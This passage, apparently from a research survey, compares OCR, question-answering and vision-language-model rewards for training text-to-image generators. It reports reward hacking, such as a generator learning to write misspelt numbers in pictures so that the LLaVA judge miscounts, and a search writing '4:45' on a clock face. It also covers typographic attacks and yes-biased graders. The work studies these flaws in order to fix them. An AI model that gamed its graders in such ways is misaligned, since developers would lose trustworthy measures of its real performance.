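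The two TextPecker models are versions of Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B that Zhu and colleagues trained on their annotated data. The originals scored 0.032 and 0.183 in English, so the improvement came from that data, not a larger model. TextPecker also had an advantage because its training and test pictures came from the same process. On pictures from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, one TextPecker model scored 0.752 with ordinary lettering and 0.571 with extremely stylised fonts.

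In *TextVerifier*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder outside test with newer models. They collected 7,358 Chinese characters from 308 generated pictures, and human annotators confirmed 642 as errors. Many of these errors were small, such as one missing stroke in a character that was still readable.

| Checker | Errors found (of 642) | False alarms (of 6,716) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 37 | 57 | 0.101 |
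| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 347 | 1,122 | 0.329 |
| PP-OCRv6 confidence, best cut-off | 400 | 479 | 0.526 |
| TextPecker (Qwen3-VL version) | 491 | 531 | 0.590 |
| TextVerifier | 551 | 113 | 0.844 |

TextVerifier is Chen and colleagues' own model, so this time the comparison favoured it. TextPecker's lower score may partly reflect a different definition of error, since its annotators marked distortions that interfered with recognition. The general models' results are harder to explain in these ways. GPT-5.6-sol missed 94% of the errors, so a year of progress in general models had not fixed the problem.

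In this test, the confidence of an OCR system, PP-OCRv6, was a better guide than either general model in the table. *VAR RL Done Right* (2026) weights part of its OCR reward by the recogniser's confidence. *TextRefine* (2026), a method for editing text on product posters, rewards the probability that the recogniser assigns to the requested character, so a damaged character can lose some reward even when the final reading is right. But confidence is also unreliable. Chen and colleagues show PP-OCRv6 assigning a confidence above 0.99 to a plainly wrong character, and a cut-off of 0.90 caught only 223 of the 642 errors.

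*TextAlign* (2026) instead asks a vision-language model three yes/no questions, about the whole picture, the words and the individual characters. The character question is the doubtful one, because general models did poorly in both tests.

### A reward that counts malformed characters

One half of TextPecker's reward compares the requested words with the words in the picture. The program pairs them so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. Each pair adds its edit distance as a fraction of the word's length, and each unpaired word adds 1. The program then divides the total by the larger of the two word counts and subtracts the result from 1. In this comparison, a marker for a malformed character counts as a wrong character.

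The other half is a structural score:

$$S_Q = \text{clip}\left(1 - \omega\,\frac{N_a}{N_P},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

$N_P$ is the number of characters in the picture, $N_a$ is the number that TextPecker flags as malformed, and clip keeps the result between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues set ω to 5 for training because strong generators seldom malform characters, but the errors are jarring when they do. With this setting, one flagged character in ten lowers the structural score to 0.5, and two in ten lower it to 0.

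Applied to the restaurant sign, the rewards come out as follows, assuming that TextPecker flags the malformed N and the OCR system repairs it.

| Picture | OCR formula | OCR code that accepts extra text | TextPecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| RESTAURANT, clean | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| RESTAURENT, clean | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| RESTAURANT, malformed N | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| RESTAURANT twice, clean | 0 | 1.0 | 0.75 |

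TextPecker reverses the ranking of the misspelt sign and the malformed one. The heavy penalty also means that wrongly flagging one letter of a perfect sign lowers the reward by 0.30. In Chen and colleagues' test, TextPecker wrongly flagged about 8% of the correct characters. If such errors were independent, more than half of all perfect ten-character lines would lose reward. TextPecker does worst on stylised fonts, so a policy could learn to use plainer ones.

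### What training with each reward achieved

Zhu and colleagues trained each of three generators twice with Flow-GRPO, once with an OCR reward and once with TextPecker's reward. They tested the generators on 314 English prompts, and Qwen-Image also on 417 Chinese ones, with four pictures per prompt. In the table, "structure" is the share of characters that TextPecker did not flag, and "text" is its word-matching score.

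| Generator | Structure: before | OCR | TextPecker | Text: before | OCR | TextPecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.671 | 0.940 | 0.959 | 0.265 | 0.462 | 0.506 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.672 | 0.976 | 0.988 | 0.336 | 0.602 | 0.719 |
| Qwen-Image, English | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.729 | 0.827 | 0.837 |
| Qwen-Image, Chinese | 0.933 | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.810 | 0.874 | 0.897 |

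The OCR reward greatly improved the shape of the letters, even though its formula doesn't measure shape. FLUX's share of malformed characters fell from about 33% to 2.4%, compared with 1.2% under TextPecker's reward. In English, the OCR reward alone produced roughly 90% or more of the structural gain from TextPecker's. A badly broken English letter is often read as a different letter or missed entirely, which raises the edit distance and so lowers the reward. Recognisers do sometimes read malformed letters as correct ones, but such cases were evidently a small part of what these generators learned from.

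For Chinese, the OCR reward delivered only half of the gain. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between scripts to the fact that a recogniser usually still reads a malformed Chinese character as the intended one. Passing such a character is also more clearly a mistake than passing a malformed Latin letter. Most people would say that a restaurant sign with a crooked N still has the right word on it, but a Chinese character with an extra stroke may not be a character at all. *Decompose Radicals, Then Reward* (2026) adds that an OCR reward can give the same feedback for different errors inside a character. The paper proposes a reward that breaks each character into components and gives credit for getting closer to the correct form, and reports better results than both OCR rewards and TextPecker.

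Part of TextPecker's lead over the OCR reward comes from matching text word by word, not from noticing malformed letters. On FLUX, its text score was 11.7 points higher. When Zhu and colleagues added the parts of their reward one at a time, word-by-word matching with the ordinary OCR system accounted for 4.2 of those points. Replacing the OCR system with TextPecker's reader added 5.8, and the structural score added the last 1.7.

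### Scores from other graders

TextPecker supplied both the reward and the scores in that table, so the scores have the same weakness as GenEval results after training on GenEval.

Zhu and colleagues also report the original scores from three public benchmarks, which are computed with other text readers. The TextPecker-trained generators beat the OCR-trained ones in nine of eleven comparisons and lost the other two by less than half a point. This is decent evidence that the generators' text became more readable, though these readers also fail to detect malformed characters.

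On the CVTG-2K benchmark, the TextPecker-trained version of Stable Diffusion scores 8.3 points higher than the OCR-trained version by the benchmark's own word accuracy, but 7.8 points lower by TextPecker's text score. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that OCR-based scores overrate malformed text. However, TextPecker's structural scores for the two versions are nearly identical, 0.943 and 0.944, so malformed letters can't easily explain the disagreement.

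Chen and colleagues provide better evidence. They trained Qwen-Image with several rewards and graded its Chinese characters with TextVerifier. A reward based only on recognition raised the share of correct characters from 81.2% to 82.2%. TextPecker's reward raised it to 91.9%, slightly more than the 91.5% achieved when TextVerifier itself was the reward. TextPecker's reward therefore improved Chinese characters even as measured by a grader not used in that training. The recognition reward's gain of one percentage point in Chinese is the strongest evidence against relying on OCR alone.

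Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas*, compared the OCR reward with TextPecker's again while developing a third. With FLUX, the structure scores on Zhu and colleagues' test were almost the same, at 0.838 with the OCR reward and 0.836 with TextPecker's, but word accuracy on CVTG-2K was 0.686 with the OCR reward and 0.772 with TextPecker's. With Qwen-Image-2512, a newer generator that already wrote well, OCR training lowered English word accuracy on CVTG-2K from 0.844 to 0.832, while TextPecker's reward raised it to 0.870. An OCR reward seems to help most when the generator writes badly, and its mistakes may matter more once few real misspellings remain.

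Hu and colleagues also examined lettering that generators add on their own. Half of their 600 test prompts specify no text, but generators often put words on a box or a shopfront anyway. The English letters in this unrequested text scored 0.252 out of 1 for Qwen-Image-2512 before training, 0.273 after OCR training and 0.269 after training on TextPecker's reward. Hu and colleagues' reward scores stray lettering separately, with full marks if there is none, and their full method reached 0.496. Their own model graded the lettering, so the exact size of that gain is uncertain.

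Human ratings could settle much of this, but Zhu and colleagues report none for their trained generators. Hu and colleagues report that people preferred their method to the alternatives, but that does not show whether people would prefer TextPecker's pictures to those from OCR training.

In the supplement to *TextPecker*, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that training on a text reward alone makes the pictures look worse. The same loss appeared in Flow-GRPO's OCR training without a KL penalty, which a later section examines. In a second set of experiments, Zhu's team added PickScore and the aesthetic score to each text reward and used a more stable training method. TextPecker's version again beat the OCR version on nearly every benchmark, but its lead in English text score shrank from 11.7 points to 2.3 on FLUX and grew from 1.0 to 6.8 on Qwen-Image. The results cover only the lettering, so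 they don't show whether the added rewards restored the pictures' quality.

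## What do question-answering scores ask, and what do they leave unasked?

An object detector can count monkeys and a text recogniser can read a sign, but neither can tell whether a dog looks wet. A model that answers questions about pictures can try to, so question-answering scores work with almost any prompt. They depend on choosing the questions and answering them, and a generator can raise its score by exploiting faults in either step.

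### From a prompt to a list of questions

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, had the language model GPT-3 split each prompt into its elements, such as objects, colours, numbers and positions, and write two questions about each. For the "four" in "four brown monkeys on a red bench", these could be "Are there four monkeys?" and "How many monkeys are there?", both with a short list of possible answers. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program drops any question where the two disagree. A visual question-answering model then answers the remaining questions from the picture. The score is

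$$\text{TIFA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{a}_i = a_i]$$

where $a_i$ is the expected answer to question *i*, $\hat{a}_i$ is the answer from the picture, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the picture shows three brown monkeys on a red bench. The prompt has six elements (four, brown, monkeys, on, red, bench), which give up to twelve questions. If there are twelve and the model answers them all accurately, only the two answers about the number of monkeys differ from the expected ones, and the picture scores 10/12, or 0.83.

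In *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023) found two problems with question lists such as TIFA's. Some questions overlap, so asking both "Is there a motorcycle?" and "What type of vehicle is this?" counts the motorcycle twice. In a manual check of 30 prompts, only 65% of TIFA's questions were unique. Answering models also give contradictory answers, for example that there is no motorcycle and that the motorcycle is blue.

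Their method, usually shortened to DSG, has one yes/no question for each fact and records which questions depend on which. "Are the monkeys brown?" counts only if the answer to "Are there monkeys?" is yes. If $v_i$ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", then

$$\text{DSG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i \prod_{j \in D(i)} v_j$$

where $D(i)$ is the set of questions that question *i* depends on. The three-monkey picture scores 5/6, again 0.83. An empty red bench scores 2/6, because without monkeys their number, colour and position can't count. Without the dependencies, a model that called the missing monkeys brown would raise that to 3/6.

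### One question for the whole prompt

VQAScore, from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (2024), needs no list. The program puts the whole prompt into one question, "Does this figure show 'four brown monkeys on a red bench'? Please answer yes or no." The answering model assigns a probability to every word it could produce next, and the score is the probability of "Yes":

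$$\text{VQAScore} = P(\text{Yes} \mid \text{picture}, \text{question})$$

The three-monkey picture might score 0.3 if the model detects that a monkey is missing and 0.95 if it doesn't. A low score doesn't show which part of the prompt the picture failed to match.

T2I-R1, a training method from 2025, uses a similar reward called an outcome reward model (ORM). This is a vision-language model fine-tuned to answer whether a picture matches its prompt. The score again comes from the probability of "yes", but that probability now depends partly on the examples used in the fine-tuning.

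### Why the choice of average matters

For GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues combined the two approaches in a score called Soft-TIFA. It has one question for each requirement, and in place of a right or wrong answer it uses the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to the expected one. The program then takes either the arithmetic or the geometric mean:

$$S_{\text{AM}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \qquad\qquad S_{\text{GM}} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i\right)^{1/N}$$

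Suppose the answering model assigns a fairly high probability to everything in the three-monkey picture except the count, which gets only 0.10. The policy could then improve its score in two ways.

| Picture | Five easy requirements | Count | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.95 each | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Easy requirements made clearer | 0.99 each | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
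| Count made more convincing | 0.95 each | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

With the arithmetic mean, making a brown monkey more obviously brown raises the reward as much as making progress on the number does. With the geometric mean, progress on the number raises the reward nearly six times as much as the color change. Many checklist rewards, including Ban and colleagues', use the fraction of "yes" answers, which is an arithmetic mean.

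The same generator can score very differently under the two means. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* that Qwen-Image-2512, before any extra training, scored 78.3 out of 100 on GenEval 2 by the arithmetic mean and 31.8 by the geometric mean. It met most individual requirements but often failed at least one in a prompt.

These two numbers also show that the answering model's probabilities must often be extreme. If it had never given an expected answer a probability below 0.10, an arithmetic mean of 78.3 would mean a geometric mean of at least 57. For the geometric mean to be 31.8, some of the probabilities must be around 0.005 or lower.

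Such tiny probabilities could cause trouble in training. If the probability of the right count rises from 0.001 to 0.01 and the other five probabilities stay at 0.95, the geometric mean rises from 0.30 to 0.44, though the model is still nearly certain the count is wrong. The policy could get that gain without drawing a fourth monkey. The arithmetic mean would barely change. Group-relative training would also magnify the small differences within a group of scores between 0.998 and 0.999. Both effects follow from the formulas, but how often policies exploit them is unknown.

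Rounding the probabilities to "yes" or "no" would remove these tiny differences but also discard useful information. Ramos, Godinho Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DEPICT*, tested this on pairs of pictures whose captions use the same words in a different order. A question list matched both pictures to their captions in 65% of cases when it used probabilities and in 49% after rounding.

The geometric mean is still a more lenient measure than the share of prompts that people judge entirely right. Human annotators judged that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 31.0% of GenEval 2's prompts entirely right, but its geometric mean was 44.6. The geometric mean was higher for all eight generators that Kamath and colleagues tested, because one failed requirement lowers it without bringing it to zero.

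### Which design agrees best with people?

Kamath and colleagues measured how often each score ranks a correct picture above an incorrect one, where 50% is chance. With the same answering model, Soft-TIFA reached 94.5% using the geometric mean and 93.0% using the arithmetic mean, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. VQAScore also became less accurate on generators newer than its answering model, while Soft-TIFA was less affected.

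A question list should do well on this kind of test, since GenEval 2's prompts combine separate requirements and its questions come from the same templates as the prompts. Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) likewise argue in *EvalMuse-40K* that a single yes/no question handles fine detail poorly. On more varied prompts, the ranking can reverse. Ramos and colleagues compared the designs on GenAI-Bench, where people rated 9,600 pictures from 1 to 5. They used a recent model, Qwen3.5-27B, to answer the questions. The table gives rank correlations with the human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

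| Prompts | DSG | Soft-TIFA (arithmetic) | VQAScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.549 | 0.546 | 0.698 |
| Basic skills only | 0.591 | 0.661 | 0.685 |
| Including spatial relations | 0.571 | 0.610 | 0.690 |
| Including counting | 0.472 | 0.534 | 0.596 |
| Including negation | 0.260 | 0.062 | 0.534 |

On basic prompts, Soft-TIFA is almost as good as VQAScore. Most of VQAScore's overall lead comes from harder prompts, above all those that involve negation. But these comparisons rest on correlations across pictures made for many different prompts, and group-relative training needs a score that correctly ranks pictures made for the same prompt. A score could correlate well across prompts by tracking how hard each prompt is.

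### When the expected answer is always "yes"

Soft-TIFA does badly on negation because its scoring program takes the shortcut of counting "yes" as the right answer to every question. For the prompt "a red bench with no monkeys", the question writer asks "Are there monkeys?", so a picture of a bench full of monkeys scores higher than a correct one.

Ramos and colleagues tested this on photographs, each with one correct caption and three wrong ones. Soft-TIFA's rule picked the correct caption 19% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, and only 3% of the time when the correct caption was a plain negation. VQAScore, whose question contains the word "no", was right 85% of the time. An image generator trained on Soft-TIFA's rule would presumably learn to draw whatever the prompt excludes. GenEval 2 has no prompts that exclude things, so its scores wouldn't reveal the problem.

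Their remedy is to have the model answer each question twice, once from the picture and once from the prompt alone. If $p^v$ and $p^t$ are the two probabilities of "yes", the score for the question is roughly

$$a = p^v p^t + (1 - p^v)(1 - p^t)$$

which is high when both answers are "yes" or both are "no". This rule picked the correct caption 88% of the time. Because one model gives both answers, a mistaken assumption that affects both will still look like agreement.

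Even on ordinary prompts, it is hard to tell how much a score depends on the picture when the expected answer is almost always "yes". Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, generated questions for thousands of COCO captions. "Yes" was the expected answer to 99.7% of TIFA's yes/no questions and to all of DSG's, and the first option was correct in 94% of TIFA's multiple-choice questions. A program that always answered "yes" or chose the first option would therefore match about 97% of TIFA's expected answers without using the picture.

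Answering models are known to favour "yes", and they may also guess from what is usual. Most monkeys are brown, so a model may confirm that the monkeys in a picture are brown when they are grey. When Ross and colleagues replaced the answering model with a text-only language model, the scores were only slightly lower than with pictures. This result doesn't show whether the cause is a habit of saying "yes" or guessing from what is usual, since both lead to the same answers. The visual models' scores fell sharply when the researchers swapped in random pictures, so these models did use the pictures to some extent.

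A bias towards "yes" does less damage in group-relative training than you might expect from these numbers, because the question-answering model answers the same questions about all 24 pictures in a group. If it says the monkeys are brown whatever the picture shows, an arithmetic mean of the answers rises by the same amount for every picture and the advantages don't change. The policy can't exploit such an answer, but it can't learn from it either, so nothing stops it from making the monkeys grey.

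The bias matters more when a developer trains on every picture that scores above a fixed cut-off. In Ross and colleagues' data, scores fell steeply as the number of questions rose, so a fixed cut-off would select pictures more for having short, easy prompts than for being well drawn.

### Wrong answers that a policy could learn to produce

An image generator can exploit a scoring model's error when some feature of the picture triggers it. Cho and colleagues found that PaLI almost always answered "yes" to questions such as "Does the text say 'Diffusion Models'?" when the picture contained any text. A generator trained on PaLI's answers could score well on these questions by drawing any text-like scribble.

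They also compared three answering models with people, question by question, on pictures from three generators.

| Type of question | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Colour | 79–84% |
| Whole objects | 79–83% |
| Spatial relations | 72–78% |
| Number | 64–67% |
| Lettering | 14–25% |

Agreement on lettering is far below what guessing would achieve, so the models must be making the same mistake repeatedly. On prompts about counting, PaLI gave the three generators scores of 70–73%, while people gave them 45–48%, so the model passed many pictures that people rejected. If a picture shows three monkeys, the model is quite likely to answer "yes" incorrectly to "Are there four monkeys?"

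These models date from 2023. Their successors answer much better, but counting is still a relative weakness. In Ramos and colleagues' comparison, all three designs agreed less with people on prompts that include counting than on prompts that include spatial relations. Counting may not be the only cause, because a prompt can involve several skills.

The answering model can also misjudge correct pictures. Real COCO photographs should match their own captions almost perfectly, but Ross and colleagues found that they scored only 83% on TIFA and 79% on DSG, about two points below one generator's pictures on both. The researchers suggest that real photographs are more crowded and harder to interpret. If so, a policy could raise its score by drawing emptier scenes. This is an inference, since the generators they tested had not trained on these scores.

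### What no question covers

Question lists cover the wording of a prompt well. Cho and colleagues found that DSG's questions included between 96% and 100% of the facts stated in the prompts. Negation is again the exception. When Ramos and colleagues reproduced the step that extracts those facts, the step extracted no facts from 47% of captions that were plain negations, so no questions could be written for them.

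The larger omission is everything the prompt leaves unstated. People who ask for "four brown monkeys on a red bench" don't add that each monkey should have one head, so no question checks for it. A lion beside the bench wouldn't lower the score either, because all six questions are about the monkeys and the bench. Marjit and colleagues note that most question-based methods overlook realism and structural distortion, and that VQAScore can miss fine distortions.

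Ramos and colleagues deliberately instruct their question writer never to ask about style, mood, aesthetic quality or how well something is depicted, because such questions get unreliable answers. Cho and colleagues likewise found that models agreed with people on only 21–24% of questions about style, and that people often disagreed among themselves about whether a picture was "highly detailed". As with GenEval's realism ratings, leaving these questions out suits a benchmark better than a training reward.

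Li and colleagues observed this kind of blind spot when they trained generators with the help of prompts rewritten by a vision-language model instructed to favour sunset light. With one such method, Qwen-Image-2512's geometric mean on GenEval 2 rose from 31.8 to 37.6, while more than 80% of its pictures showed a sunset that the test prompts hadn't requested. The sunsets came from the rewritten prompts, so the policy wasn't exploiting Soft-TIFA, but the score could still rise because none of its questions covered the light. The same method reached about 44 without the sunset instructions, so the unwanted scenery may have made some of the requested details harder to produce.

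### Training on the fraction of "yes" answers

Li and colleagues also trained Qwen-Image-2512 directly on a question-answering score. The reward was the fraction of questions that the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B judged a picture to satisfy. They used DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method for flow models, with 800 training prompts and one picture per prompt in each round. After four rounds, they tested the generator on GenEval 2.

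| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-TIFA, arithmetic mean | 78.3 | 76.4 |
| Soft-TIFA, geometric mean | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| Score from a different model family (InternVL3.5) | 48.8 | 44.6 |
| PickScore | 23.86 | 23.78 |

All four measures fell. If the policy had exploited the reward, the arithmetic mean, which is close to what it trained on, should have risen while the other three stalled or fell. In a separate experiment with 400 training prompts, the same method moved the geometric mean by one point or less on three generators. The policies evidently learned little, so these runs are a weak test of reward hacking.

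The likely reason is that each prompt had only one picture. Without a second picture for the same prompt, the program can't distinguish a good picture from an easy prompt, and the answering model's biases no longer cancel out. With four pictures per prompt, the geometric mean reached about 38, six points above the starting score. Qwen3-VL-8B, which graded this result, belongs to the same family as the reward model and may share some of its mistakes, so the true gain could be smaller.

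## What do generators learn from a vision-language model that describes, rates or criticises their pictures?

A question-answering score reduces a vision-language model's reply to a yes, a no or a probability. The same kind of model can also write freely about a picture, and developers use these VLM judges in four ways. Suppose the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the picture shows three.

| Use | What the judge might write | What the generator trains on |
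|---|---|---|
| Description | "Three monkeys sitting on a branch" | How closely the description resembles the prompt |
| Rating | "Match to prompt: 2 out of 4" | The number |
| Comparison | "The second picture is better" | The winner, or a score based on many such choices |
| Correction | "Four brown monkeys side by side on a log" | What the generator would do with the new prompt |

Descriptions, ratings and comparisons all become a score that the generator is trained to increase. Training on corrections may not use a score, and it fails differently.

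### Comparing a description with the prompt

Black and colleagues used descriptions in 2023 with their training method DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation). The vision-language model LLaVA answered the question "what is happening in this image?", and another program compared the answer with the prompt. The reward was BERTScore recall, which is roughly

$$R = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c}\ \max_{j \in d}\ \text{sim}(i, j)$$

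where *c* is the set of words in the prompt, *d* the set of words in the description, and sim a language model's estimate of how close two words are in meaning. For each word in the prompt, the program finds the closest word in the description, then averages the results. Other words in the description cost little or nothing, so the policy can add things to the picture almost freely.

The training prompts combined 45 animals with three activities, such as washing dishes. The pictures came to match their prompts much better, and the improvement carried over to new animals and to new activities such as taking an exam. Nearly all the pictures also became more cartoon-like, which no prompt had requested. Black and colleagues suggest that animals doing household chores may usually be cartoons in the generator's original training data, or that LLaVA, the judge, may find simple cartoons easier to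 recognise. In that second case, the generator changed its style to suit the judge. Scoring cartoons and photographs of the same scenes would help to settle this, but they report no such test.

### Writing the answer in the picture

In another run, the prompts simply named a number of animals. The policy learned to write something like the requested number in the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. In the published example, the words "sixx ttutttas" appear above eight turtles. The prompt was presumably "six turtles", and the lettering would have raised the score as follows:

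1. LLaVA receives a picture with eight turtles and some lettering that looks like "six turtles". Counting eight similar animals is difficult for a model of that period, while the lettering seems to supply the answer.
2. LLaVA treats the lettering as evidence and describes the picture as showing six turtles.
3. BERTScore finds both words of the prompt in the description and returns a high score.
4. DDPO standardises this score against the running average for the same prompt. "Six" and "eight" are close in meaning, so the lettering may gain only a little over an honest description, but as in GRPO, even a small lead can push the policy hard.
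5. The update makes lettering more likely, and the cycle repeats.

The spelling didn't have to be right, much as a malformed N can pass for an N in OCR training. A stricter comparison of the two texts wouldn't have prevented this false pass, because the description was already wrong. Black and colleagues don't report how often the lettering appeared, so we know that a policy can learn this trick, but not how readily it does so.

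Text in a picture that misleads a vision model is called a typographic attack. *QuISE* (2026) recounts earlier findings that a misleading label could override what a picture showed when CLIP classified it. *SCAM* (2025) found that misleading text in real-world pictures lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and that larger models that generate text behaved similarly. Those tests used fixed pictures, whereas Black and colleagues' image generator learned the attack during training.

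No published training run appears to have reproduced the counting trick with a judge from 2025 or 2026. The closest case is in *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps* (Sabour, Albergo and colleagues, 2025), which leaves the generator unchanged and searches for a high-scoring picture during generation. The prompt asked for an analog clock showing exactly 4:45, and the reward was based on how strongly a vision-language model preferred "yes" to "no" when asked whether the clock showed that time. The search found a high-scoring picture with "4:45" written on the clock face but the hands in the wrong position.

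Sabour and colleagues first tried a longer question that ruled out known cheats. This worked for a few conditions, but with four or more, the search tended to settle on poor solutions. They got better results by asking separately whether the hour hand was between 4 and 5, the minute hand at 9 and the second hand at 12, then adding up the scores. Writing the time on the clock doesn't directly answer any of these questions.

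The clock shows that lettering could still fool a judge in 2025, but the search had an advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning because it used the reward's gradient, which indicates how to change the picture to raise the score. A policy trained with GRPO must first happen to produce lettering that raises the score. The lack of a repeat in training is weak evidence that newer judges are safe, since it may only mean that nobody has published the same experiment. Ban and colleagues found that some reward models still encourage garbled text that the prompt didn't request.

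### Ratings and comparisons

A vision-language model can also rate a picture without describing it first. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes a reward based on asking a vision-language model whether a picture matches its caption. Used alone, this reward led to obvious quality problems and no consistent style. Asking separate questions about the match and the quality seemed to work much better than asking one question about both, which agrees with the clock experiment.

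*RationalRewards* (2026) has a judge rate several aspects of a picture and averages the applicable ratings equally. As with the arithmetic mean of question scores, the generator can make up for a poor match to the prompt with better picture quality.

A judge that compares pictures doesn't need a fixed scale. In *WeLM-Image* (2026), a vision-language model learns to choose between two pictures for the same prompt, judging composition, lighting, texture and overall appeal. A second model then learns from these choices to score each picture separately, which is quicker during training. But comparing pictures with each other can't penalise a flaw they all share, such as plastic-looking fur on every monkey.

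### What the judges notice

Whatever the format, the reward depends on which features of a picture affect the judge's answer. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026) compared several multimodal models with more than 40 AI researchers. The researchers compared pairs of generated pictures overall and on six attributes, and the models then made the same comparisons.

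GPT-4o agreed with people best on whether the requested objects were present, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation was 0.40 for anatomy, 0.38 for aesthetics, 0.35 for artifacts and 0.34 for style. Some of the difference may come from noise in the human ratings, because people often marked style and artifacts as "not relevant", which left fewer ratings. Only one person rated each pair, so we can't tell how well two people would have agreed.

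The models also seemed to combine the attributes differently from people. People's overall preferences were strongly related to every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were closely related to that attribute. A policy trained on Claude's overall rating might therefore gain more from adding a missing monkey than from repairing a fused limb, even where people would care more about the limb. These correlations don't prove what caused each rating.

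Parthasarathy and colleagues then tested some attributes separately, using artificial pictures with known answers. Guessing would be right about half the time in each test below. In the anatomy test, they rendered a 3D human body, half the time with joints bent in ways no real body allows.

| Question | Human evaluator | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best specially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
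| Is this body anatomically possible? | 78.2% | 51.6% | 52.0% | 57.6% |
| Are the objects in the stated positions? | 99% | 75.2% | 71.0% | 91.2% |
| Is the picture in the stated style? | 79% | 61.8% | 60.4% | 81.8% |

Special training closed the gap on style and nearly closed it on position, but barely helped with anatomy. The general models often rejected valid poses such as running or kicking a ball. When asked to estimate the joint angles first, they gave reasonable angles, but their final answers were still close to chance.

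A generator trained on such a judge would get little useful guidance about anatomy and might even learn to draw people standing still. That last effect is a guess, since Parthasarathy and colleagues didn't train any generators on these ratings. Their evidence on artifacts is weaker than on anatomy because they had no separate test for artifacts, but it fits with Hong and colleagues' finding that generators trained on several kinds of reward produced unrealistic artifacts that still scored highly. The general models in Parthasarathy and colleagues' study all date from 2024, and a later section considers whether stronger judges do better.

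### Learning from a critic's corrections

A written correction can specify what the generator should change, unlike a rating of 2 out of 4. In the November 2026 study that introduced the Hindsight Twins method, Li and colleagues examined what else a generator learns from such corrections, using the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-32B as the critic.

The generator draws one picture for each prompt, and the critic checks it against every requirement. If the picture fails, the critic identifies the phrase it doesn't match, describes what it shows instead, and writes a more explicit version of the whole prompt. The program then adds noise to the failed picture and passes it to two copies of the generator, a teacher that receives the critic's prompt and a student that receives the user's. The student learns to make the same prediction as the teacher, a method called distillation. This is meant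 to make the student respond to "four brown monkeys" as well as the teacher responds to the more explicit version.

The critic has to rewrite the whole prompt because the original already contains the right answer. For all 1,341 valid errors from the first round of training, a direct correction would have replaced a phrase such as "four brown monkeys" with itself. The critic therefore expanded the prompts from a median of 10 words to between 22 and 25, adding scenery or lighting in 59–74% of its revisions. In one example, it put the four monkeys on a mossy log at sunset.

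Li and colleagues show why the scenery dominates what the student learns. Consider four prompts:

| Symbol | Prompt |
|---|---|
| *c* | four brown monkeys |
| *h* | three brown monkeys |
| *r* | four brown monkeys on a mossy log at sunset |
| *r′* | three brown monkeys on a mossy log at sunset |

If *v*(*p*) is the teacher's prediction for the noisy picture with prompt *p*, the change that the student has to learn is

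$$v(r) - v(c) = [v(r) - v(r')] - [v(c) - v(h)] + [v(r') - v(h)]$$

The brackets $[v(r) - v(r')]$ and $[v(c) - v(h)]$ both contain the difference between four monkeys and three, so subtracting one from the other removes most of the correction. The remaining bracket, $[v(r') - v(h)]$, contains the log and the sunset. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the correction accounted for only 5.7% of the squared size of the change at high noise levels, where the picture's layout takes shape.

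An alternative, the cross-author pair, uses $v(r) - v(h)$, which contrasts the critic's correct prompt with an incorrect one in the user's words. This restores the difference between four and three but keeps all the scenery.

### The sunset test

Li and colleagues measured how much the student learns from the critic by giving the critic the sunset instruction mentioned earlier, one added line that applied to every rewritten prompt. The line hardly affected the critic's ability to find errors. On the same 800 pictures, the critics with and without it agreed on about 99% of pass-or-fail decisions.

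The table shows the results for Hindsight Twins, the cross-author pair and ordinary distillation from the rewritten prompt. The score is GenEval 2's geometric mean out of 100, and "sunsets" is the percentage of pictures in sunset light.

| Generator | Measure | Before | Ordinary distillation | Cross-author pair | Hindsight Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Score | 19.6 | 19.4 | 16.0 | 30.2 |
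| | Sunsets | 2.2 | 82.1 | 99.6 | 2.4 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | Score | 31.8 | 31.2 | 37.6 | 49.3 |
| | Sunsets | 1.4 | 87.1 | 98.6 | 1.2 |
| FLUX.2-klein | Score | 23.5 | 22.8 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| | Sunsets | 2.7 | 85.0 | 89.9 | 2.1 |

With ordinary distillation, the share of Stable Diffusion's pictures with sunsets rose from 2.2% to 82.1%, while its score barely changed. The score ignores unrequested lighting, so anyone watching only the score would have missed the change.

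Because the official GenEval 2 grader and the critic are both Qwen models, Li and colleagues also used InternVL3.5-38B as a held-out judge. It answered the GenEval 2 questions again and estimated how likely each picture was to be lit by a sunset. When a Qwen model repeated the sunset ratings on 12,000 pictures, its ratings had a correlation of 0.98 with InternVL's. Both raters are models, but they disagree far too little to explain a rise from about 2% to over 80%.

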